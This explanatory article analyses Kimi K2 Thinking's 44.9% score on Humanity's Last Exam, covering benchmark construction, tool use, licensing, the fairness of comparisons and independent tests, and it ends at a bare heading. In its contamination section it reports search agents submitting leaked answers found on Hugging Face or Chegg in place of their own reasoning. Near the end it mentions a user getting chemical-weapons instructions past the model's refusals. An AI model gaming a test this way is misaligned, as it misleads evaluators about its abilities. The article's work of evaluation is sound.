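# Kimi K2 Thinking's 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam and the debate over open and closed AI models

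## What did Moonshot AI report in November 2025?

Kimi K2 Thinking is a large language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 6 November 2025. Anyone can download its weights, the trained numbers that determine its output. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, reported a "state-of-the-art" score of 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of very hard academic questions. The model could use a search engine, a Python interpreter and a web browser while answering.

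The announcement's chart compared K2 Thinking's 44.9% with the scores of two closed models, which outsiders can use only through a service run by the developer or a partner. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 41.7% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 32.0%. K2 Thinking takes only text as input, so Moonshot used the 2,158 HLE questions that need no image. That means the model answered about 970 questions correctly, some 70 more than GPT-5. The same day, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) asked in *Kimi K2 Thinking* whether an open-weight model had for the first time become competitive with the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

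### The exam

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data and model evaluations, released HLE in January 2025. They made it because older exams were no longer useful for comparing the leading models, which already scored above 90% on MMLU, a broad academic test that had once looked hard. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented the new exam as the "final" benchmark of closed-ended academic questions, which have one checkable answer. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) dropped that claim from the version published in *Nature* a year later, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

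Nearly 1,000 people wrote the questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. They competed for a $500,000 prize pool ($5,000 for each of the best 50 questions, $500 for each of the next 500) and for co-authorship of the paper.

The submission system first tested each question on the leading models of the time: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It added two more OpenAI models if the question had no image. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since models sometimes guess correctly. About 13,000 questions passed, out of more than 70,000 attempts.

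Human reviewers with graduate degrees then helped the question writers tighten the wording, and the organisers and a second set of experts picked the final questions. They also kept a private set to check later whether a model had just memorised the public one. The public set held 2,700 questions at first. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, it was down to 2,500 by April 2025, after outsiders submitted corrections and questions that a web search could easily answer were removed.

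Because HLE kept questions that existing models had failed, early scores were low partly by construction (GPT-4o got 2.7% and o1 got 8.0%), and the first few points of progress meant little. This is mostly not a concern at 44.9%. However, the models used to filter the questions all came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which may have made the exam slightly harder for those models' successors. It is hard to say how much of this effect would remain for GPT-5.

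Humanity's Last Exam also contains mistakes. Reviewers did not have to check every solution in full. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI later had students from top American universities work through samples of the questions, and estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4%. A model that answered every question correctly would therefore probably still lose marks. The two organizations have since started HLE-Rolling, a version they keep correcting, and Scale Labs dates the latest release to 17 September 2026.

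Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, biology and medicine 11%, and computer science and AI 10%. About 14% of the questions rely on an image, and 24% are multiple choice. One published sample question is about a small oval bone in hummingbirds, embedded in the sheet of tissue where a tail muscle attaches: "How many paired tendons are supported by this sesamoid bone?" The answer is a single number that few people would know from memory.

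Short answers make automatic marking possible. OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini compares each response with the official answer and marks it right or wrong, accepting an equivalent fraction where the official answer is a decimal. As *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out, "I don't know" scores no points, so a model cannot lower its accuracy by guessing.

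The exam's makers wrote that a high score would demonstrate up-to-date scientific knowledge and expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions. They said it would not on its own suggest "autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence", because the exam consists of structured problems and leaves out the open-ended part of research, which includes finding a problem worth solving.

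### What "with tools" means

K2 Thinking scored 44.9% on HLE when it could search the web, open pages and run code before answering. Moonshot reported a score of 23.9% without tools, when the model had only its own knowledge and reasoning, so nearly half of the headline score depended on the tools.

A language model produces only text, so it can't run a search engine by itself. It writes a request in an agreed format, naming the tool and the input. Ordinary software outside the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then continues, and may write another request. In the sample code on NVIDIA's *kimi-k2-thinking* (2025), a page that reproduces much of Moonshot's documentation, this process repeats until the model writes a reply with no request.

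Another published HLE sample, from computer science, shows how such a loop might go. Two counters sit on neighbouring points of a network. At each step, a coin toss selects one counter, which jumps to a random neighbour of the other counter's point. The task is to identify in which of five classes of network the process always settles, from any start, into a state where every permitted placement is equally likely.

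1. *Think.* The model writes out some reasoning: each option is a claim about every network in a class, so a single counterexample eliminates it.
2. *Search.* It sends a query for known results about random processes of this type.
3. *Read.* It opens a promising page and finds a standard theorem. A process like this can settle into one distribution only if every placement is reachable from every other.
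4. *Compute.* It writes a short program that lists all the placements on a small network and checks which ones connect. On a square they fall into two groups that never mix, and two of the five options are gone.

The model then reasons from the program's output, picks another network to test, and repeats this until one option remains. For the hummingbird question, the same loop would consist almost entirely of searching and reading, because there is nothing to calculate.

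Real runs can be much longer than this. Moonshot showcased a doctoral-level mathematics problem that took 23 rounds of reasoning and tool use. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* describes the model looking up literature, running calculations and arriving at the correct answer. Moonshot said the model could make up to 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help, although it capped the HLE runs at 120 steps. According to NVIDIA's page, earlier models began to degrade after 30 to 50 steps.

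That persistence matters because the exam's makers had tried to remove questions that could be answered by searching. They looked for questions that a model got right with search and wrong without it, then inspected those by hand. But they used the search versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Perplexity's Sonar. A model that can follow one lead to the next for a hundred steps might well find answers that those models couldn't find in early 2025. This could be a weakness of the exam or the skill being tested, depending on what one wants the exam for. The 44.9% is a score for the model together with its tools and the software around them. Moonshot AI warned that the chat mode on its website, which had fewer tools and allowed fewer turns, might not reproduce the benchmark scores.

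### The model and its licence

K2 Thinking is the reasoning version of Kimi K2, which Moonshot had released in July 2025. It has one trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word). It has a "mixture of experts" design, in which many of the model's layers contain 384 separate sub-networks. A selection mechanism sends each token to eight of them, and every token also passes through one shared sub-network. This keeps the computation per token close to that of a far smaller model, though all one trillion parameters must still be held in memory.

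To make that easier, Moonshot stored the expert sub-networks at 4-bit precision, so each stored weight takes one of sixteen values. Rounding this coarse usually hurts models that reason at length, because they generate so much text. Moonshot simulated the rounding during the later stage of training, which let the model adjust to it. The download was 594 gigabytes, compared with just over a terabyte for the earlier K2, and text generation was roughly twice as fast. The company ran all its benchmarks at this precision, so the published scores are for the compressed model that people can download. Willison relayed one developer's report of running it on two high-end Mac desktops.

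Moonshot said it had trained the model end to end to alternate between reasoning and tool calls, but it disclosed little else about the training. DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Results, Open Weights* lists the specific training methods and datasets as undisclosed.

This is why "open-weight" describes the model better than Moonshot's own term, "open-source". An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters others can download and run, whatever its licence and whether or not its training data is public. K2 Thinking clearly meets this definition. It falls short of open source for two separate reasons, which people often confuse.

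Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) adds a condition to the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K2". Willison called the result "not quite open source". The original K2 had come with the same clause in July, when Willison (2025) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* that it does not meet the standard definition of open source, which the Open Source Initiative maintains. The clause affects very few firms. Interconnects' *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal* called it "somewhat annoying" but easy to comply with, while agreeing that it conflicts with open-source principles.

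The other ground, which seems the stronger one, is what Moonshot did not release. The Open Source Initiative holds that weights alone are not enough, because nobody can reproduce the model or audit how it was made without the training code and either the training data or a full description of it. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2* records that Moonshot published the weights but only parts of the training code. Outsiders can run K2 Thinking on HLE but, as with GPT-5 and Claude, they cannot search its training data for the exam's questions, which had been public since January.

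Moonshot published the much larger Kimi K3 in July 2026. Willison (2026) observed in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the company now consistently used the term "open weight". The new licence also required a separate agreement from any business that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million a year.

### The rest of the scoreboard

HLE was the first of six results in the announcement's chart, and the other five were more mixed. Willison transcribed the percentages below on the day of the announcement.

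| Benchmark | Task | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, with tools | Expert-level academic questions | 44.9 | 41.7 | 32.0 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 60.2 | 54.9 | 24.1 |
| Seal-0 | Collecting current information | 56.3 | 51.4 | 53.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 71.3 | 74.9 | 77.2 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | The same, in several programming languages | 61.1 | 55.3 | 68.0 |
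| LiveCodeBench v6 | Competition programming | 83.1 | 87.0 | 64.0 |

K2 Thinking generally led on tasks that required searching for information and reasoning about it. The clearest example is BrowseComp, where it scored about twice the human baseline of 29.2%. However, the longer results table on NVIDIA's page shows GPT-5 narrowly ahead on the Chinese-language version of BrowseComp (63.0% to 62.3%) and on a test of financial research (48.5% to 47.4%).

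Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest of the three models on HLE and BrowseComp but highest on both SWE-bench programming tests, which are the closest of these tests to the paid work of software engineers. On SWE-bench Verified, K2 Thinking trailed GPT-5 by 3.6 points and Claude by 5.9, both wider margins than its 3.2-point lead over GPT-5 on HLE.

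## Was the comparison with GPT-5 and Claude like for like?

The comparison was mostly like for like. Moonshot ran GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with tools on the same 2,158 text-only questions as K2 Thinking, and there is no sign that it put GPT-5 at a disadvantage. But K2 Thinking's lead over GPT-5 is small, and ordinary differences in set-up could explain much of it. The "state-of-the-art" claim is weaker, because xAI had already reported a higher score in July.

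Moonshot AI's model card, the documentation published with the weights, has three rows for HLE. A dagger marks the rivals' scores that Moonshot measured itself. Moonshot took the others from the developers' announcements and public leaderboards.

| Setting | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Grok 4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Kimi K2 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 23.9 | 26.3 | 19.8† | 25.4 | 19.8 | 7.9 |
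| With tools | 44.9 | 41.7† | 32.0† | 41.0 | 20.3† | 21.7 |
| Heavy | 51.0 | 42.0 | – | 50.7 | – | – |

Grok 4 is a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and DeepSeek-V3.2 is an open-weight model from another Chinese developer. "Heavy" means a system makes several attempts at a question in parallel and merges them into one answer.

Without tools, GPT-5 scored 2.4 points higher than K2 Thinking. Tools added 21.0 points to K2 Thinking's score, 15.4 to GPT-5's and 12.2 to Claude's. So K2 Thinking's lead depends entirely on how much each model gained from searching, browsing and running code in a set-up that Moonshot built.

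### The test conditions

With tools, K2 Thinking could take up to 120 steps per question and use up to 48,000 reasoning tokens in each step. That allows 5.76 million reasoning tokens per question, 60 times the 96,000-token limit in the no-tools test. Few questions can have needed close to that many, but the "with tools" row still reflects the effect of extra reasoning as well as the tools.

During long runs, web pages and program outputs pile up in the text the model is working from. K2 Thinking can handle 256,000 tokens at once. When tool results pushed a run over that limit, Moonshot's software hid all the earlier tool outputs and let the model continue. The exam's usual judge, o3-mini, marked the final answers using the official prompts.

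Moonshot AI wrote that it tested rival models "under the same conditions" when it could find no public score, with GPT-5 set to high reasoning effort. This avoids the common problem of comparing scores that each developer obtained with different tools. But the conditions may not have suited every model equally well. Moonshot had trained K2 Thinking to alternate between reasoning and tool calls, perhaps with tools much like those in the test, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models around their own tools.

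DeepSeek-V3.2 shows why this could matter. In Moonshot's test, tools raised its score by just half a point, while the September version of Kimi K2 gained almost 14 points. DeepSeek's model may have been bad at using tools, or Moonshot's set-up may not have worked well with it, and the table alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Text-only scores and full-set scores

Moonshot's with-tools score for GPT-5 can be checked against the one OpenAI had published. OpenAI reported 35.2%, well below the 41.7% that Moonshot measured. However, OpenAI used the full set of questions, while Moonshot used only the text-only subset. The two results are easier to compare as numbers of correct answers than as percentages.

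- OpenAI's 35.2% of 2,500 is 880 correct answers.
- Moonshot's 41.7% of 2,158 is about 900 correct answers.

Even if all 880 of GPT-5's correct answers in OpenAI's run had been on text-only questions, it would have scored only 40.8% on that subset. GPT-5 can read images, so it presumably got some image questions right, which would make its actual text-only score lower. GPT-5 therefore seems to have done slightly better in Moonshot's set-up than in OpenAI's. Moonshot's notes give no full-set score for Claude, so they can't be used to check its 32.0% in the same way.

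K2 Thinking's score leaves out the image questions, but it would still beat GPT-5 if every one of them were counted as wrong. By the same arithmetic, its 44.9% is about 969 correct answers. That is 38.8% of the full exam's 2,500 questions, 3.6 points above OpenAI's 35.2% for GPT-5.

The choice between the full set and the text-only questions does matter for Grok 4, though. xAI's official full-set score with tools was 38.6%, or about 965 correct answers, almost the same as K2 Thinking's 969. On text-only questions, K2 Thinking leads by 3.9 points. Someone who wants a model for text will care more about the text-only comparison, but a ranking on "Humanity's Last Exam" could be based on either unless it specifies which.

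Moonshot was fair to GPT-5 in the no-tools row too. It used 26.3%, a text-only score from Scale AI, and disclosed in a footnote that OpenAI's official full-set figure was 24.8%. The exam makers' paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, reports a GPT-5 score of 25.3% on the full set, plus or minus 1.7 points.

### Was 44.9% "state-of-the-art"?

Moonshot's announcement called 44.9% a state-of-the-art score without qualification, but in July 2025 xAI had reported 50.7% on the text-only questions for Grok 4 Heavy, its parallel version of Grok 4. Moonshot's own model card includes that higher score. The announcement's claim holds only among models making a single attempt, which excludes heavy systems such as Grok 4 Heavy.

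There is a decent case for excluding them, because K2 Thinking's heavy mode uses eight attempts and so costs at least eight times as much as a single attempt. But a reader who saw "state-of-the-art" next to a chart comparing K2 Thinking only with GPT-5 and Claude would not have known that other results had been left out. This was partly because nobody kept an agreed record. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* describes "widespread confusion" about the best result and attributes it partly to Scale AI's official leaderboard leaving out tool use.

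In heavy mode, K2 Thinking scored 51.0%, compared with 50.7% for Grok 4 Heavy. The difference is six or seven questions, far too few to establish that either system was better.

The heavy row also contains the least fair comparison in the table. It compares K2 Thinking's 51.0% with 42.0% for GPT-5, but the 42.0% is the official score of GPT-5 Pro, OpenAI's more expensive version. K2 Thinking's score covers only the text-only subset, while GPT-5 Pro's covers the full exam. K2 Thinking answered about 1,101 questions correctly, which would be 44.0% of the full exam if it got every image question wrong. Its lead over GPT-5 Pro would then be two points instead of nine.

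Grok 4's single-attempt score shows how much the test set-up can change a result. xAI reported 41.0% on the text-only questions, and Moonshot got 38.6% when it tested the model itself. To its credit, Moonshot put the higher number in the table. Moonshot's 38.6% is identical to xAI's score on the full question set, so one of the two may be a copying error. If 41.0% and 38.6% are both right, the same model's score differed by 2.4 points between the two companies' tests, which is three-quarters of K2 Thinking's lead over GPT-5.

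### Finding the answers online

A model that can search the web might find the exam itself. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) named and measured this problem. The researchers worked at Scale AI, which had helped to create HLE. In May and June 2025 they gave the exam to three search agents from the company Perplexity and logged every page the agents retrieved. They then looked for copies of HLE on Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets.

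Hugging Face users must fill in a form to access the official copy of HLE, but other users had uploaded open copies with the answers. Each agent retrieved one of these copies for about 3.4% of the questions (80 to 86). In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, compared it with the answer in the leaked copy, and submitted the leaked one.

Higher accuracy on those questions would be weak evidence by itself, because the questions might just be easier. So Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again, and accuracy fell by roughly 15%. Across the whole exam, that is a difference of about half a point at most, which is small but enough to reorder models with close scores.

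The effect was much larger for K2 Thinking. Moonshot AI disclosed in a footnote that the model scored 51.3% when it could access Hugging Face. Moonshot blocked the site for the published result "to ensure a fair and rigorous comparison". The 6.4-point difference is about 138 questions, slightly more than the gain from running eight attempts in parallel.

The effect was much bigger than for Perplexity's agents, probably partly because a model with 120 steps has many more chances to find a leaked copy. More copies may also have appeared by November. The search tool matters too, since Han and colleagues found that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using their own search tools, almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. They suspected that those tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

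Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the higher number and not using it as the headline. But if K2 Thinking was this good at finding leaked answers on Hugging Face, it may also have found some on other sites.

Blocking one site still leaves copies of benchmark questions in research papers, blog posts and sites that mirror Hugging Face pages. Some uploaders had removed the "canary string", a marker that dataset makers include so that others can detect and filter copies. When Han and colleagues restricted searches to pages from before HLE's release, scores were lower than in unrestricted runs, most visibly for Perplexity's Deep Research agent. This suggests that newer pages were helping. Some of that help could have been legitimate, and Perplexity's date filter was imperfect, so the experiment doesn't show how many answers leaked.

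A later study, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), looked for the leaks directly by using a language model to check whether the pages an agent opened contained the answer to its question. Most of the tests used Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions. In one run, on a set called MedQA, the agent found the answer on Chegg, a homework-help site, and dropped its own reasoning.

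Their sample included 149 questions from HLE. The agent found an explicit answer for only three of these, and got all three right. Wang and colleagues' claim that contamination inflated the HLE score by up to 4% seems too strong. The figure appears to come from comparing the agent's overall accuracy (24.8%) with its accuracy on questions where no suspicious link appeared in the search results (20.8%). Those are different sets of questions and may differ in difficulty. Three leaked answers out of 149 could add at most two percentage points.

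I find their comparison of search systems more informative, though it used MedQA and not HLE.

Gemini Deep Research, Google's agent, opened a page containing both the question and its answer for 60 of the first 100 questions. An agent from the Chinese company StepFun did so for nine. Valyu's agent, which seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, did so for none. Two "with search" scores can therefore reflect very different exposure to leaked answers.

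This is a reason to prefer Moonshot's own measurement of GPT-5 to OpenAI's published score, if GPT-5 had the same search tool and Hugging Face block. Leaked answers would still be a problem, because a model that searches for longer would find more of those the block missed. A net gain of 69 leaked answers would account for K2 Thinking's whole lead. Moonshot's notes mention no filter besides that block, and no check of the transcripts for leaked answers.

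### How much can 3.2 points mean?

Chance contributes to any difference between two scores. If we treat HLE's questions as a random sample of possible questions, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 2,158 questions, this is about 1.1 points for both K2 Thinking and GPT-5. If we also treat the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval for K2 Thinking's lead is roughly 0.2 to 6.2 points.

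K2 Thinking's lead over GPT-5 with tools narrowly passes the usual test for statistical significance, while GPT-5's 2.4-point lead without tools just misses, with an interval from −0.2 to 5.0. K2 Thinking's 12.9-point lead over Claude is far too large to be due to chance.

The calculation is rough. Both models answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question would probably give a narrower interval, but Moonshot's table has only totals. The company also listed how many times it ran several other benchmarks, but not HLE, so 44.9% may well come from a single run. The interval also covers only sampling error, not leaked answers or the kind of set-up difference that seems to have changed Grok 4's score by 2.4 points.

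Errors in the answer key add more uncertainty. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, checked HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions against published research. The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* that FutureHouse judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions. Phan and colleagues partly replicated the finding but estimated the share at about 18%.

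This is probably partly because the exam kept only questions that the leading models got wrong, and a question with a wrong official answer will nearly always pass that filter.

A larger audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the errors don't hurt every model equally, so they could change the ranking as well as lower the scores. Experts, assisted by models, reviewed all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 as they stood, revising 1,143, and leaving 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions changed only the written explanation, which isn't used in scoring, so these counts don't show that most of HLE's answers are wrong.

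Most of the models tested gained 7 to 10 points on the corrected exam. Claude Opus 4.5 led the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 by 5.1 points on the original text-only questions, and the corrections cut that lead by two to three points. Zhai and colleagues tested neither K2 Thinking nor GPT-5, so their results don't show which way a corrected key would move the November comparison. They work at Alibaba, which makes competing models, and they used AI answers to help find errors, which might have tilted the corrections towards answers that models tend to give. Even so, correcting the answer key alone changed the gap between two models by nearly as much as K2 Thinking's 3.2-point lead.

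HLE-Rolling should reduce this problem over time. According to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, HLE-Rolling launched in October 2025, a month before K2 Thinking came out. Moonshot's results table doesn't include it.

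## What did independent testers find?

Outside testers got nearly the same result as Moonshot on HLE without tools, but nobody appears to have published a re-run of the test with tools, where Moonshot reported 44.9%. In wider tests, K2 Thinking came close to GPT-5 on short questions with checkable answers and beat it at one kind of tool use, but was clearly behind on long programming and security tasks.

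### The score without tools

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, published its results the day after the release. *Kimi K2-Thinking - Everything you need to know* (2025) gives a score of 22.3% on HLE without tools, the highest the company had measured for an open-weight model. Moonshot's own figure was 23.9%. Language models pick words partly at random, so scores usually differ between runs, and chance alone could explain the 1.6-point difference.

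*Top Agentic Results, Open Weights* lists the company's scores for the closed models as 26.5% for GPT-5 and 23.9% for Grok 4. The models rank in the same order in Moonshot's table, but GPT-5's lead over K2 Thinking is 4.2 points in the company's results, compared with 2.4 in Moonshot's.

An outside listing gave K2 Thinking 23.9% without tools, while Moonshot's 44.9% was a score with tools. Some early commentary compared the two, making it look as if the score had almost halved when someone else ran the test. The listing may not even have been an independent measurement, since Moonshot had itself reported exactly 23.9% without tools. The fair check is to compare that figure with the independent result without tools, 22.3%, which is close enough to support it.

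### Why the 44.9% is hard to repeat

To reproduce the score, a tester would need both the weights and the software that Moonshot AI ran around the model. Moonshot published the step limit, the reasoning budget and the rule for hiding old tool outputs, but its testing notes name neither the browsing software nor the search engine, which can affect how many leaked answers a model finds. Moonshot's chat product was not a substitute for this setup, as the company warned.

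The web has also changed since November 2025. In a re-run today, the model might find newer copies or discussions of the questions and score higher as a result. A tester who blocked more sites than Moonshot did might get a lower score, and it would be hard to tell whether the model was worse than advertised or the filter was better. Repeating the comparison with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would also require the original versions of those models, which only their developers can keep available, whereas anyone who saved K2 Thinking's weights can still run exactly the same model.

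Scores on Humanity's Last Exam often lack independent replication. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the team that runs the WeirdML coding benchmark, traced the sources of scores on 17 benchmarks and classed open-weight models' scores on this exam as largely self-reported or submitted.

The 44.9% is still the developer's own measurement. The matching score without tools makes it more believable, but does not verify the 21 points that came from tools.

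### Short questions and tool use

The best outside evidence that K2 Thinking was good with tools is its score on τ²-Bench Telecom, a test in which a model acts as a customer-service agent and has to use tools to deal with a customer's problem. K2 Thinking scored 93%, the highest result Artificial Analysis had measured, and the next-best models scored 87%. This supports Moonshot's general claim about tool use, though customer service is very different from searching for an obscure fact about hummingbird anatomy.

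That test is one of ten in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which also covers science questions, competition mathematics, programming, long documents and HLE without tools. K2 Thinking scored 67 on the index, one point below GPT-5. The next-highest open-weight models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and M2, from the Chinese company MiniMax, which both scored 61.

A US government evaluation was less flattering overall but found much the same on short questions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested K2 Thinking in November and published *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* in December 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable model from a Chinese developer at the time of its release. HLE was not among the tests. These are some of the results, as percentages of tasks solved:

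| Benchmark | Task | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Broad academic knowledge | 89.3 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 83.8 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 93.1 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 84.3 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |
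| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 56.2 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting known security flaws | 50.5 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench | Security-competition problems | 40.0 | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |

In the first four rows, K2 Thinking trailed GPT-5 by at most 7.6 points and outscored it on one of the two mathematics tests. It also beat Claude Opus 4, a closed model from May 2025, on three of the four.

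### Programming and security work

The results are quite different in the last three rows, where GPT-5 led by 6.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, 15.1 on CVE-Bench and 33.5 on Cybench. On Cybench, K2 Thinking also scored lower than gpt-oss, an open-weight model that was already three months old.

CAISI called K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. That is fair for most of the results in the table, but it understates the 13.8-point gain on CVE-Bench. On Cybench, K2 Thinking showed no improvement.

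Moonshot and CAISI both ran SWE-bench Verified, so it also provides a useful check on Moonshot's reported scores. Moonshot reported 71.3% for K2 Thinking, and CAISI measured 56.2%. GPT-5 fell too, from 74.9% in Moonshot's table to 63.0% in CAISI's test, so most of the drop probably came from CAISI's test set-up and not from anything Moonshot did. GPT-5's lead still grew from 3.6 points to 6.8. A similar shift on HLE would have eliminated K2 Thinking's 3.2-point lead.

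Artificial Analysis's programming results support the same conclusion as CAISI's, though the index score of 67 obscures this. K2 Thinking ranked first or joint first among open-weight models on all three of its coding tests, but among all models it ranked sixth on Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line tasks), seventh on SciCode (scientific programming) and second on LiveCodeBench.

The largest gap of all came from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

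1. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of software, machine-learning and security tasks, and records how long they take.
2. It gives the same tasks to a model, usually six times each.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
4. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

K2 Thinking's time horizon was 58 minutes, according to METR figures that a commenter quoted under *How far behind are open models*. GPT-5's was 138 minutes on the same version of the test (METR, 2026). Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, reached 56 minutes. So K2 Thinking was roughly level with a closed model from nine months earlier on this measure, though it nearly matched GPT-5 on Artificial Analysis's index.

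These estimates are rough. The 95% interval for GPT-5 ran from 68 to 281 minutes, and the interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose estimate was close to K2 Thinking's, ran from 28 to 94. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks would take a person between one and four hours, the range that separates K2 Thinking from GPT-5. The later version of the test has more long tasks and puts GPT-5 at 214 minutes, but METR re-tested only 14 of its 33 models, and K2 Thinking was not one of them. Comparing K2 Thinking's 58 minutes on the earlier version with GPT-5's 214 on the later one would therefore exaggerate the gap.

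A forum user, louismegatron, used METR's data to argue that a cheaper model could make up for a lower success rate by attempting each task more than once. If a model solves a task with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, so two attempts would raise a 50% chance to 75%. After another user doubted that attempts at the same task are independent, louismegatron went back to the results for individual tasks. On tasks beyond a certain length, K2 Thinking almost always failed, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, two closed models from the same month, sometimes succeeded. Repeated attempts help little when *p* is close to zero. louismegatron conceded that the original method was flawed, but still expected repeated attempts to help on tasks that both kinds of model could do.

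### Hosts, token limits and cost

Much of the disagreement between the testers comes from the types of task they used. Artificial Analysis and CAISI both found K2 Thinking near GPT-5 on knowledge and mathematics, but further behind on most programming work. METR tested only programming. An average over ten mixed tests and a measure of long software tasks can produce very different results for the same model, and both can be correct.

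But some of the difference may come from how the testers ran the model. METR keeps many of its tasks private, so it needs a host that promises not to store them. For K2 Thinking it used Novita AI, a third-party company. The WeirdML team, which takes the same precaution, warned that such hosts sometimes run open-weight models with subtle bugs that are hard to detect, which would make the models look worse than they are. METR looks for a host with "stable, correct inference", and there is no direct evidence that this one was faulty. A subtle fault could explain some of the gap with GPT-5, but it seems unlikely to explain why K2 Thinking's time horizon was less than half as long.

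Token limits are another likely cause. K2 Thinking used 140 million tokens on Artificial Analysis's tests, more than any model before it and about twice as many as GPT-5. A limit on output therefore lowers its score more than the scores of models that write less. Vals AI, another tester, allowed 32,000 output tokens per answer, a third of the reasoning budget that Moonshot used for GPQA and for HLE without tools. Vals AI also set the model's randomness lower than Moonshot had.

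K2 Thinking seems to have sometimes failed for reasons that had little to do with a question's difficulty. *VeRA* (2026) tested 16 models on rewritten mathematics problems and repeated its main comparisons without K2 Thinking because the model's scores were so erratic. K2 Thinking got 59.6% on past problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, while the other 15 models averaged 91.8%. On one pair of problem sets, it scored 15.1% on the easier set and 45.7% on the harder one. Unfinished answers or a badly configured host could explain that pattern, but weak mathematical ability can't, and CAISI had measured 84.3% on similar problems. Lech Mazur, who runs several puzzle benchmarks, reported that the model fell into reasoning loops and failed to answer many of the questions. He saw the same behavior on Moonshot's own platform, so third-party hosts were not the only problem.

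The long answers also complicate the claim that K2 Thinking was cheap. Running Artificial Analysis's full set of tests on it cost $356 at Moonshot's standard price, compared with $913 for GPT-5 and $41 for DeepSeek-V3.2. But in that first week, Moonshot's standard service produced only about eight tokens per second, so a 30,000-token answer would take over an hour. Moonshot's faster service ran at about 50 tokens per second, but the same tests cost $1,172 on it, more than on GPT-5.

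### What users reported

Users' reports were mixed and surprisingly few for a model with these scores. Several people praised its writing. One user with no interest in coding or mathematics found it "obviously worse" than GPT-5, though by a modest margin, while another preferred its explanations of type theory, a branch of logic and computer science. A third found it useless in a companion app that depended on long, dense background information. Some users said it invented few facts, but others caught it inventing sources. David Manheim, who works on AI risk, said it gave detailed instructions for making chemical weapons after minimal effort to get around its refusals.

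The download figures also suggest limited early interest. According to CAISI, K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face a month after release as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. These figures are weak evidence about quality, because few people own hardware that can hold a 594-gigabyte model and the count leaves out everyone who used it through Moonshot or another host.

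CAISI also tested K2 Thinking for political censorship. In Chinese, K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points on average, similar to the most censored DeepSeek model CAISI had tested. In English, the figure was 7%.

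## Did the score show that open models had nearly caught up?

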